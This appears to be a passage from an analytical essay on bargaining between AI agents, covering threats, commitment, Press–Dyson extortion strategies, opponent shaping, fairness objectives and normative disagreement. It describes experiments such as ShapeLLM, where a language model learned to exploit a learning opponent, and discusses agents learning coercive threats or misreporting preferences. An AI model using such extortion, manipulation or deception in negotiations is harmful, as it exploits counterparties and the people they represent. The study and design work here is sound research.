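Each agent does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both make their threats and reach the same deal they would have reached if neither had. But their position is now more dangerous, because a misunderstanding that ends the talks would leave them with (−50, −25) instead of (0, 0).

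All four deals in the table are Pareto-efficient, including the coerced ones. The waste appears only when an agent carries out a threat. If A alone makes its threat and B refuses, they get (−5, −20), which is worse for both than walking away.

### Commitment makes threats and promises believable

If B refuses, A's threat takes 5 points to carry out and gains A nothing. If A is purely self-interested, it would rather not carry it out, and if B knows this, B can ignore the threat. Nash's solution therefore requires the agents to commit to their threats before they bargain.

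Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the same two players meet repeatedly. Reputation is one reason. If carrying out the threat once would convince B to accept (60, 20) next time instead of insisting on (50, 25), A would lose 5 points now and gain 10 later. The threat would then be worth carrying out if A valued later points more than half as much as present ones.

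Schelling describes several other ways to make a threat believable. Someone can stake their reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party that penalizes backing down, or send an agent whose instructions are hard to change. A software agent could suit this last method well. If A's owner published its code and could not alter it before the deadline, B could check that the agent would lose 5 points to make B lose 20.

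An agent that is easy to predict may even have an advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses a case in which only one side can predict the other. The predictable side can make commitments that the other can verify, much as if it had moved first. For example, if B could predict A perfectly, A would only need to decide firmly to carry out its threat for B to know that it would.

Not every commitment is coercive. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can now get at most $16,000 from him. But if she refuses, she keeps her house and is no worse off than if she had never met him, so this is hard bargaining. (If she has made the same kind of bet about not selling below $19,000, neither can give way, and they lose a sale that both wanted.)

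Commitment also makes trust possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Thomas Hobbes's argument that whoever performs first in a bargain has no assurance that the other party will follow, unless some power can compel that party to do so. Suppose A has to hand over its Y before B hands over its X. A self-interested B might keep both, so A refuses to trade and they stay at the inefficient even split. If B could bind itself to deliver, both could gain. But if A could use the same technology to bind itself to harming B unless B accepts its terms, A could demand most of that gain.

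Designers may be able to let agents bind themselves to agreements while limiting their ability to bind themselves to threats. As Kiener notes, the law can treat consent given under coercion as invalid. A platform for software agents could similarly enforce agreements that both sides had signed but decline to enforce one agent's promise to hurt another. An agent could still make its threats credible through its reputation, its published code or a contract made elsewhere, but it would lose an easy way to do so.

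### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also force an uneven split without announcing anything. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does.

Take the payoffs from the earlier training experiments, which are in the table below. A player that always defects is sure of at least 1 point a round, so we can treat anything above 1 as surplus. Suppose that a player called E wants three times as much surplus as its opponent, F. If $e$ and $f$ are their scores in a round, E wants the following gap to average zero:

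$$g = (e - 1) - 3(f - 1).$$

E can achieve this by choosing its next move at random, with odds that depend only on the last round:

| Last round | Scores (E, F) | Gap $g$ | Chance that E cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Only E cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 0 |
| Only F cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The chance in the last column is $1 + g/13$ if E has just cooperated and $g/13$ if it has just defected. After mutual cooperation, for example, $g = -4$, so the chance is $1 - 4/13 = 9/13$.

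Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that such a rule works. The expected change in E's probability of cooperating from one round to the next is always the expected value of $g/13$. If we add up these changes over $N$ rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the difference between E's first and last probabilities, which is at most 1 in either direction. The expected average of $g$ is therefore never more than $13/N$ from zero. As the game gets longer, E's average surplus approaches three times F's, even if F knows exactly what E is doing.

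More generally, let $P$ be the score for mutual defection and $\chi$ the ratio that E wants. Let $c$ be 1 if E has just cooperated and 0 if it hasn't. E's chance of cooperating next is

$$c + \phi\,[(e - P) - \chi(f - P)],$$

where $\phi$ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. In the example, $P = 1$, $\chi = 3$ and $\phi = 1/13$.

If F always cooperates, E cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average, so E gets 3.73 points a round and F gets 1.91. If F always defects, both soon get 1 point a round. F can't raise its score without raising E's by three times as much, and F does best by always cooperating. The result is Pareto-efficient because it is an average of rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which only F does.

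This is extortion in the sense that F does worse by resisting than by complying. Whether it is also coercion depends on the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, E is bargaining hard, because F can still get the 1 point a round that mutual defection would give it. But neither player can leave the game, so no outcome clearly corresponds to having no dealings.

### Why extortion often fails

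Extortioners do badly against each other. If E wants three times F's surplus and F wants three times E's, both conditions hold only when neither has any surplus, so they each get 1 point a round. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, in which players copied successful strategies, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations. When extortion spread, extortioners met each other more often and lost their advantage.

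The result changed when the two players came from separate populations, as buyers and sellers might, so extortioners never faced one another. In one simulation, modelled on hosts and the microbes that live inside them, the hosts adapted more slowly, learned to extort and took more than 90% of the surplus. A company with a fixed agent might have a similar advantage over customers whose agents keep adapting to it.

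People also refuse to go along with extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what they were playing. Some faced extortionate programs, one of which used the probabilities in the table above. Others faced a generous program, which never aimed to earn more than they did. Every student could have earned the most by always cooperating.

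The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned about €0.19 and €0.21 a round, less than the roughly €0.24 the generous programs earned. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less a round, while the program earned 2.9 cents less.

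One possible explanation is that the students didn't have enough time to learn that cooperation paid. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) makes this objection and concludes instead, as its title indicates, that extortion does better than generosity. But slow learning doesn't fully explain the first experiment's results. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortioners rose only from 30% to 40%, although both kinds of program gave similar financial incentives. More than half of the students also said that equality had influenced their decisions.

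An agent trained only to raise its own score wouldn't share that concern for equality. If it learned well, it would eventually cooperate with the extortioner, as Press and Dyson predicted. The human results are therefore a better guide to how people would respond to an extortionate agent than to how two reward-maximising agents would treat each other.

Extortion also does better when one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could have another replaced. Of the 29 people in that position, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't extort, while their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only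 in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

The scoring rule can also encourage extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which players could earn a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. Players who behaved like extortioners had earned less than generous players before the bonus was introduced, but the bonus made extortion profitable. A developer who scores an agent by how far it beats the other side could unintentionally create the same incentive.

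### Shaping an opponent that learns

A human extortioner has to choose the strategy, but an agent could discover something similar through training. Research on opponent shaping suggests how. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its own parameters, $\theta_1$, to raise its expected return, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and treats the opponent's parameters, $\theta_2$, as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

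$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that the opponent's next learning step will make. Because that step depends on how agent 1 behaves, agent 1 can try to steer it. When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat instead of constant defection.

LOLA has to know how its opponent learns, and it looks only one step ahead. Later methods, including one called M-FOS from 2022, avoid both problems by letting an agent play against an opponent through many of its updates and rewarding it for the total. (Advantage Alignment, which trained the reciprocating agents we met earlier, belongs to the same field.)

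*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to language models as a method called ShapeLLM. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The opponent updated its parameters after each 20-round episode to raise its own score. The shaper updated its parameters only after five episodes, to maximise its total score across all five. Its prompt included the previous round and a running count of earlier outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn to give up points early if doing so taught the opponent a habit that the shaper could exploit later.

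The table shows average points per round after training, with the shaper's score first in the last column:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 points instead of 5. The shaper therefore came close to the highest possible score. It began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less.

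This went further than Press and Dyson's extortion, which always leaves an opponent with at least the score for mutual defection. The opponent here could have guaranteed 1 point a round by always defecting, but got 0.10. It cooperated because its training had left it with a harmful habit, not because a threat made cooperation worthwhile.

The game of Chicken comes closer to a threat. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 2 points. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and both lose 5. When two ordinary learners played, one always ended up going straight and the other swerving, but which one went straight varied from run to run. The shaper went straight so often early in training that its opponent learned to swerve every time. Like Schelling's driver who can't stop, it left its opponent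 to choose between swerving and crashing.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain its success. They gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes so far in each episode. The learner did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it did better at first, but when they changed the other player's starting tendencies, it always ended up on the losing side.

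The same training could also help both players, depending on the game and the shaper's reward. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who goes alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hares, while a shaper led its opponent to the stag every time. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then taught its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return, so the opponent got 2.86 points a round instead of 1.

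These experiments don't show a language model making threats, because the agents could only choose between two moves and couldn't announce what they would do. The model was also very small, and its opponents kept retraining on their games with the shaper. An agent whose parameters stay fixed after release couldn't be shaped in this way, although a developer might later train it on records of its negotiations.

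### Does maximising reward lead to coercion?

Rewarding an agent for its own gains could encourage coercion, because the reward favours a threat as much as a good argument that works equally well. The same reasoning applied to the price negotiations. ShapeLLM adds to the concern because it trained an agent to sacrifice points so that it could exploit its opponent later.

But threats raise the reward only under certain conditions. The agent needs the means to cause harm, the other side has to believe it, and it has to give in often enough. Suppose that A could have (50, 25) without a threat. With one, it gets 60 if B yields and −5 if B refuses and A carries it out. If B yields with probability $q$, the threat pays when

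$$60q - 5(1 - q) > 50,$$

which requires $q$ to be more than about 85%. If B yields nine times in ten, A averages 53.5 with the threat, and training will make threats more common. If B yields seven times in ten, A averages only 40.5, and training will discourage them. The threat has to work so often because A is risking a good deal to get one that is only slightly better.

The calculation changes if A can back down. If B refuses a threat and they still settle on (50, 25), A has lost nothing by trying, so even a small chance of success makes the threat worthwhile. How B responds to threats therefore affects what A learns. If B always carries on as if nothing had happened, A could learn to keep making empty threats.

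The little direct evidence from negotiations between language models is consistent with this. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated meeting times, and failed talks largely offset the gains from coercion. The experiments with people had similar results, since extortion benefited the extorter mainly when one side had more power or earned a bonus for winning.

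I think the second view, that coercion depends on the environment and the opponent, fits the evidence better, but it is not very reassuring. Many language models concede readily, as the car sellers did, and an agent that can choose its partners could learn to look for the ones that give in. A threat that fails against most opponents could still benefit an agent that learned to use it only on weak ones.

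A designer can at least partly control these conditions. Schelling points out that an extortionate threat often works only if someone can attach it to a legitimate negotiation. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. Rules that keep other tariffs off the agenda can prevent this. Similarly, an agent buying parts for a company doesn't need the power to post reviews of the supplier or cancel the company's other orders with it. Without those powers, the agent could still bluff, but it would have much less to threaten with.

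## How to write concern for the other side into an agent's objective

Taking away an agent's means of doing harm doesn't change its objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. If A's objective were only its own utility and A alone decided how to divide the X and Y, it would still take everything. A designer can change that result by changing the objective.

Agent A's objective can include concern for agent B in four common ways. It can put a weight on B's utility, subtract a penalty for inequality, guarantee B a minimum, or combine both agents' gains in a single number. To compare these, we let A choose the outcome alone, so that the result depends only on A's objective. Both agents get zero utility if they make no deal.

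### A weight on B's utility

With a weight $w$, A maximises $u_A + w\,u_B$. A unit of Y is worth 1 to A if it keeps it and $2w$ if it gives it to B, so A gives up its Y when $w$ is above 0.5. A unit of X is worth 6 if A keeps it and $3w$ if it doesn't, so A gives up its X only when $w$ is above 2. Every unit of a good has the same value, so A gives away all of it or none:

- If $w$ is below 0.5, A picks (70, 0).
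- If $w$ is between 0.5 and 2, A picks (60, 20).
- If $w$ is above 2, A picks (0, 50).

Raising $w$ from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore lowers A's own payoff by 60 points, while raising it from 0.6 to 1.9 changes nothing. No weight makes A prefer (50, 25) to every other deal. At $w = 2$, A is indifferent between all the deals from (0, 50) to (60, 20), because they all score 100. A's preferred deal would change more gradually with the weight if each extra unit of a good were worth less than the one before, because the frontier would then be a curve without corners.

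### A penalty for inequality

The best-known penalty comes from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, later built into learning agents. For two agents, A maximises

$$u_A - \alpha \max(u_B - u_A,\, 0) - \beta \max(u_A - u_B,\, 0).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much being behind lowers the agent's utility, a simple model of envy, and $\beta$ sets how much being ahead lowers it, a simple model of guilt.

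While A is ahead, the formula reduces to $(1 - \beta)u_A + \beta u_B$, which has the same effect as a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ on B's utility. A therefore picks (70, 0) when $\beta$ is below 1/3 and (60, 20) when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, A gives up X only until the outcome reaches (33.3, 33.3), because the guilt penalty disappears once the two utilities are equal. As $\beta$ rises, A's choice also skips (50, 25) under this penalty.

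Envy can make an agent reject a Pareto improvement. Suppose B has an $\alpha$ of 5, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. The even split, (35, 25), is worth 25 − 5 × 10 = −25 to B after the penalty. The deal at (42, 29) gives both agents more, but it is worth only 29 − 5 × 13 = −36 to B, so B prefers the even split. With these payoffs, any $\alpha$ above 4/3 has the same effect.

### A guaranteed minimum

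A can instead maximise its own utility on condition that B gets at least $m$. If $m$ is 25, A looks for the way to provide it that reduces its own utility least. A loses half a point for each point B gains from Y, and two points for each point B gains from X. A therefore gives B all the Y, which is worth 20 to B, and then 1⅔ units of X. The result is (50, 25). A designer can select any point on the frontier by changing $m$, but has to decide first what B deserves.

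A minimum can also leave gains unused. Suppose A had no use for Y and $m$ were 10. A could meet the condition by giving B half the Y and keeping the rest, which would result in (60, 10) when (60, 20) was available. Adding a tiny weight on B's utility fixes this, because A then gives B whatever it can without lowering its own utility.

### A joint objective

If A maximises the product of the two gains, it picks the Nash solution, (50, 25). Near any deal, a point for B raises the product as much as $u_A/u_B$ points for A, so the weight on B's gain grows as B falls behind. At (60, 20) the weight is 3, which is high enough for A to give up some X. At (50, 25) the weight has fallen to 2, and A stops giving up X. The AgenticPay benchmark scores contracts partly by the product of the two sides' shares, so an agent trained to raise that score would have an objective of this kind.

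If A maximises the smaller of the two gains, it picks (33.3, 33.3).

These objectives also differ in how much they depend on the scale of B's utilities. The last column below shows what A would choose if we tripled all of B's utilities, with the result converted back to the original scale.

| A's objective | A's choice | Choice after tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Own utility only | (70, 0) | (70, 0) |
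| Own utility plus B's ($w = 1$) | (60, 20) | (0, 50) |
| Inequality penalty ($\beta = 0.8$) | (33.3, 33.3) | (60, 20) |
| Own utility, with at least 25 for B | (50, 25) | (65.8, 8.3) |
| Own utility, with at least half of B's ideal | (50, 25) | (50, 25) |
| Product of gains | (50, 25) | (50, 25) |
| Smaller gain | (33.3, 33.3) | (60, 20) |

If an agent has only a rough idea of how its utility scale compares with B's, it is safer to maximize the product of the two sides' utilities, or to require that B get at least a set share of the utility it would get from its ideal outcome.

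### Which deals an agent accepts

In a larger group, agents reach an outcome by trading items step by step, and each agent's objective determines which deals it accepts. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2005) lists several possible rules. A selfish agent accepts only deals that raise its own utility. A team worker accepts deals that raise its team's total utility, and a competitive agent accepts deals that improve its position relative to a rival. If A and B are the only agents, the last two rules amount to weights of 1 and −1 on the other's utility.

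Endriss and colleagues prove that the rule determines what kind of outcome the group reaches, whatever order the trades come in. The table applies three of their results to A and B, who start from the even split and trade only whole units.

| Agents accept a deal if | Trading ends with | In the X and Y example |
|---|---|---|
| each participant gains, counting payments | the largest total utility | A has all the X and B all the Y, with payments |
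| nobody loses and somebody gains, without payments | a Pareto-efficient outcome | one of several deals between (36, 32) and (48, 26) |
| the worst-off participant ends up higher than the lowest was before | the largest possible minimum | (36, 32) |

In the first result, selfish agents maximise the total even though none of them cares about it. This happens because they accept exactly the deals that raise the total. If a deal raises it, the agents can share the increase so that everyone involved gains. No payments can make everyone gain from a deal that lowers the total, because payments only move money between the agents. There are only finitely many ways to divide the items, so trading has to stop, and it can't stop while a larger total is available.

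The third rule is much more demanding. If A and B started at (60, 20), they would stay there under the first two rules. Under the third, A would have to give B 4 units of X to reach (36, 32), losing 24 points while B gained 12.

All three results assume that agents can find and agree on any deal, however many items and agents it involves. Suppose one agent owns two items, worth 2 and 3 to it separately but 7 together. Another agent values each at 3 and the pair at 8. If the owner sold just one item, it would lose at least 4 in value and the buyer would gain only 3, so they can reach the best outcome only by trading the pair, for a price such as 7.5. When values add up and agents can pay each other, trading one item at a time is enough. For example, A could buy B's X unit by unit, at any price between 3 and 6.

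Endriss and colleagues suggest that designers first choose the measure of welfare and then the acceptance rule that leads to it. If several owners share the cost of a satellite, each should get a fair share of its time, so the third rule may suit their agents. Strangers who trade through agents in an online market don't owe each other a fair share.

### Inequality aversion in learning agents

Hughes and colleagues tested the Fehr–Schmidt penalties on groups of five agents that learned by trial and error in two simple video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby apples unpicked. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to cooperate in either game.

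Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly did the cleaning, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining a freeloader doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt, and a single envious agent could stop the others from overpicking by fining them. But the fines used up a huge share of the group's gains.

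The best value of $\beta$ was only 0.05, which would change nothing in the X and Y example. It had more effect in these games because Hughes and colleagues applied the penalty at every step, to a running score that faded gradually. If the score faded by 3% a step, an agent one apple ahead of everyone else would lose about 1.7 points in total, more than the apple was worth. Guilt stopped helping when the researchers delayed the penalty, which suggests it worked as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

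In another of their games, one player had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that destroyed the richer player's uncollected apples. Selfish agents never pressed it because they had nothing to gain. Envious agents did, because the penalty had taught them to make the other player worse off even when nobody benefited.

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group had it. In 2025, Piche and colleagues trained language-model agents on the sum of both scores, which is a weight of 1. These agents had the same problem, doing very well together but badly against greedy opponents. A neutral party, such as the mediator in the disclosure experiments, is harder to exploit because it has no gain of its own to give away.

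### Programs that either meet their goals or don't

Some programs have goals that they either meet or miss, such as eventually answering every request. Engineers can write such a goal as a formal specification, a statement precise enough for software to check. The usual check assumes that everything around the program is trying to make it fail. This is often too pessimistic, because the other programs have their own goals.

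*Games with secure equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2006) proposes the less pessimistic assumption that each program puts its own goal first and harms the other only when doing so doesn't set back that goal. A pair of strategies is a secure equilibrium if neither program can do better by switching strategies, and neither can harm the other by switching without also harming itself.

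In an example adapted from Chatterjee and colleagues, A and B share a machine, and each wants its own job to run again and again. After A's job runs, B can continue or shut the machine down for good. If B continues, A can let B's job run, repeat its own or shut the machine down. After B's job runs, B can either let A's job run or skip it and hand the choice back to A.

Suppose A always repeats its own job and B always continues. This is an ordinary equilibrium, because B's job won't run whatever B does. It isn't secure, because B could shut the machine down, which would stop A's job and leave B no worse off. But if each lets the other's job run, and shuts the machine down when the other skips its turn, both meet their goals and neither can make the other fail without failing too.

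Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every two-player game of this kind has a single best secure outcome. To find it, their method removes the positions from which one program can succeed while forcing the other to fail, then searches the rest for a course of events in which both succeed. The guarantee therefore depends on the leverage each program has over the other, not on fairness. If A could keep its job running whatever B did and also block B's job, B's job would fail in the secure outcome.

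Retaliation can also make a system fragile, since one accidental skip would shut the machine down permanently. *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) avoids this by computing a new specification for each program. Any two programs that meet their respective specifications form a secure equilibrium. In the paper's example, neither program may enter a dead end, and each must meet its own goal as long as the other avoids dead ends too. The designer can then leave out the punishments, but must be able to make both programs follow their specifications. The algorithm can take exponential time and may miss a solution that exists. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) extends the original idea to numerical payoffs.

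In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) fix one program's behaviour in advance and treat everything around it as a single agent with several goals. They assume this agent never settles for meeting some of its goals when it could meet those and at least one more. The program passes if it meets its own goal in every case consistent with that assumption.

Their method can show a designer where to compromise. Suppose that a seller's program wants to cover its costs, while a buyer wants a low price, fast delivery and free returns. This is what the buyer can get under the seller's first policy:

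| The buyer gets | Could the buyer get more? | Seller covers its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| free returns | yes | doesn't matter |
| fast delivery | yes | doesn't matter |
| fast delivery and free returns | no | yes |
| a low price | no | no |

The program fails because the buyer might reasonably choose the low price alone. Suppose the seller adds an option with both a low price and fast delivery that still covers its costs, perhaps because it requires a larger order. The buyer no longer has a reason to choose the low price alone, so the program passes. (The pattern follows an abstract example by Bruyère and colleagues.) The seller has made a concession even though its goal doesn't mention the buyer. But the seller has no protection against a buyer who overlooks the better option.

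The check may have to cover every combination of the buyer's goals, which means 8 for 3 goals but more than a million for 20. It can save time by starting with all the goals and working down, because once it finds a combination that the buyer can get, it can skip every smaller combination within it.

Bruyère and colleagues show that when goals are written in a standard logic of time, checking one fixed program is PSPACE-complete, the same difficulty class as ordinary verification. Such problems need a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. Checking every program that an unfinished design allows is far harder and can take doubly exponential time. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) extends this analysis to goals that include minimizing a quantity, such as the time it takes to reach a target.

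### Taking advantage of a considerate agent

Once B can make demands, B can exploit A's concern for its utility. Suppose that A has an offer elsewhere worth 30 and puts a weight of 1 on B's utility. If B demands (10, 45), A compares the total of 55 with the 30 it would get without a deal, and accepts. The person A represents ends up 20 points worse off than with the other offer. A designer can prevent this by requiring A to get at least its disagreement utility, here 30, before it gives any weight to B's utility.

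That condition doesn't stop B from taking nearly all of the gain. An agent that maximises the product would accept any deal in which both sides gained something, because the product without a deal is zero. Among the four kinds of objective, only the inequality penalty makes A refuse a deal that would leave it better off. With no outside offer and an $\alpha$ of 1, A would turn down any deal on the frontier that gave it less than the 20 it gets at (20, 40).

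B can also benefit from misreporting its preferences. It does so by understating its utilities if A maximises the smaller of their two gains, as under the egalitarian rule, and by exaggerating them if A gives them a fixed weight, as under the utilitarian rule.

Rescaling doesn't help B when A guarantees it half of its ideal, but B can still gain by lying about how the two goods compare. Suppose B actually values Y two thirds as much as X but claims to value it only slightly more than a sixth as much. A still gives B all the Y, but counts it as worth little to B and so adds more X. A ends up with about 35 instead of 50, and B with about 32.5 instead of 25. The same lie works just as well when A maximizes the product of their utilities.

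This lie moves the deal along the frontier without wasting anything, but it is risky. If B claims that Y is worth only a tenth as much as X, A keeps the Y and gives B 5½ units of X. They end up at (37, 16.5), which is worse for both than if B had been honest. B can't easily tell how much it can safely lie, because the limit depends on how much A values X and Y.

### Loyalty to the person the agent represents

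A considerate agent gives away points that belong to its principal. When A picks (60, 20) instead of (70, 0), its principal loses 10 points and B gains 20. If A then moves to (50, 25), its principal loses another 10 and B gains only 5. A principal might approve of the first concession and object to the second.

Even a selfish agent has a reason to offer B something better than (70, 0) if it can foresee that B would refuse that deal or take its business elsewhere next time. Concern for the other side changes the result only when it leaves the principal worse off, so principals should at least know that their agents have it. A platform could also require it of every agent that joins, which may serve the principals better than leaving each to decide.

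Suppose that each principal is equally likely to be in A's position, with the power to choose, or in B's. These are a principal's average results, depending on which agents use a weight of 1 and which are selfish:

| | Everyone else's agent is considerate | Everyone else's agent is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's agent is considerate | 40 | 30 |
| The principal's agent is selfish | 45 | 35 |

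Every principal prefers 40 to 35, so they would all gain from a rule that made every agent considerate. But whatever the others do, each gains 5 points by sending a selfish agent. This is another social dilemma, and a principal who sends a considerate agent without assurance that the others will too risks ending up with 30.

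## How to refuse unfair demands without losing every deal

Even if every agent is designed to be fair, the agents can fail to agree because they follow different fairness rules. Suppose A follows the utilitarian rule and B follows Nash's. A proposes (60, 20) and B proposes (50, 25). Both deals are efficient and neither agent is greedy by its own standard, but if neither gives way, both get nothing.

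### Fair agents that can't agree

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Under the utilitarian rule they would both choose Bach, and under the egalitarian rule Stravinsky. Under Nash's rule they would toss a coin to decide which concert to attend together, for an average of (3, 1.5).

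If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, every rule that treats the players alike would recommend a fair coin toss, as long as both could see the result. So normative disagreement is mainly a problem when the players' positions differ, as A's and B's do.

The researchers then trained agents separately and paired them up. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. They did much worse in games with several ways to cooperate.

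In one of these games, two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins take both players to collect and benefit one player more, while others can be collected alone. A utilitarian agent always goes for the shared coins. An inequality-averse agent follows a rule under which the player who gains less from the shared coins should sometimes take a coin alone. Each agent punishes a partner that seems to be cheating. In the results below, a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

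| First player's rule | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequality-averse | Second player accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two rules clashed badly in one pairing (0.12) but not when the players swapped rules (0.92). Presumably, in the bad pairing, the second player took coins it thought it deserved, and the first player punished it for cheating. In the good pairing, each player was probably willing to let the other take more coins than the other wanted.

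The agents in the last row and column start with one rule. If the partner seems to be following the other rule, these agents choose again at random, and they punish only behaviour that fits neither rule. This flexibility prevents most of the failures, but a partner can exploit it. If B would accept either the utilitarian deal or the Nash deal, A's designer has a selfish reason to build an agent that accepts only the utilitarian one.

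Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose that, when both agents follow the same rule, neither can gain by switching strategies alone. Then agents that follow different rules each get at most the lower of their payoffs under the two rules, here 50 for A and 20 for B. An agent can do better only by yielding, which gives its partner a reason to be stubborn.

The experiments probably understate the difficulty, because the agents knew each other's rewards and chose from a short list of rules that the researchers had written.

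### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

In *Ultimatum Game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) suggests how an agent could sometimes give in without rewarding the other side for being stubborn. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it always accepts less, a proposer that knows this will offer less. If it always refuses anything under $5, two players who disagree by a cent about what is fair will lose the whole $10.

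Yudkowsky's responder accepts any offer of $5 or more. It accepts a smaller offer of $q$ dollars with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

The responder accepts a $4 offer about 83% of the time. The proposer then averages $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer, and the responder averages $3.32. The exponent is just above 1 so that the proposer's average keeps falling as its offers get worse.

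The same idea applies to A and B. B thinks (50, 25) is fair, and A demands (60, 20). If B accepts with probability $p$, A gets $60p$ on average, which is less than 50 whenever $p$ is below 5/6. The table uses $p = 0.82$.

| B's policy | Average result if A demands (60, 20) | Result if A offers (50, 25) | A does better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | (60, 20) | (50, 25) | demanding |
| Always refuse unfair demands | (0, 0) | (50, 25) | offering |
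| Accept unfair demands 82% of the time | (49.2, 16.4) | (50, 25) | offering |

Graded refusal gives A the same reason to be fair as constant refusal does, but B loses much less if A makes the demand anyway. Small disagreements also rarely prevent a deal. B could accept about 98% of the time if A asked for 51 instead of 50, but at most 77% of the time if A demanded (65, 10).

More generally, let $f_A$ be A's utility in the deal that B thinks fair, $m_A$ its utility in the deal it demands, and $d_A$ its disagreement utility. The demand doesn't pay if

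$$p < \frac{f_A - d_A}{m_A - d_A}.$$

B therefore has to know what A would get without a deal. Suppose A secretly has another offer worth 30. If B accepts 82% of the time, A averages 54.6 by demanding (60, 20), so A gains by making the demand. To prevent this, B would have to accept less than two thirds of the time.

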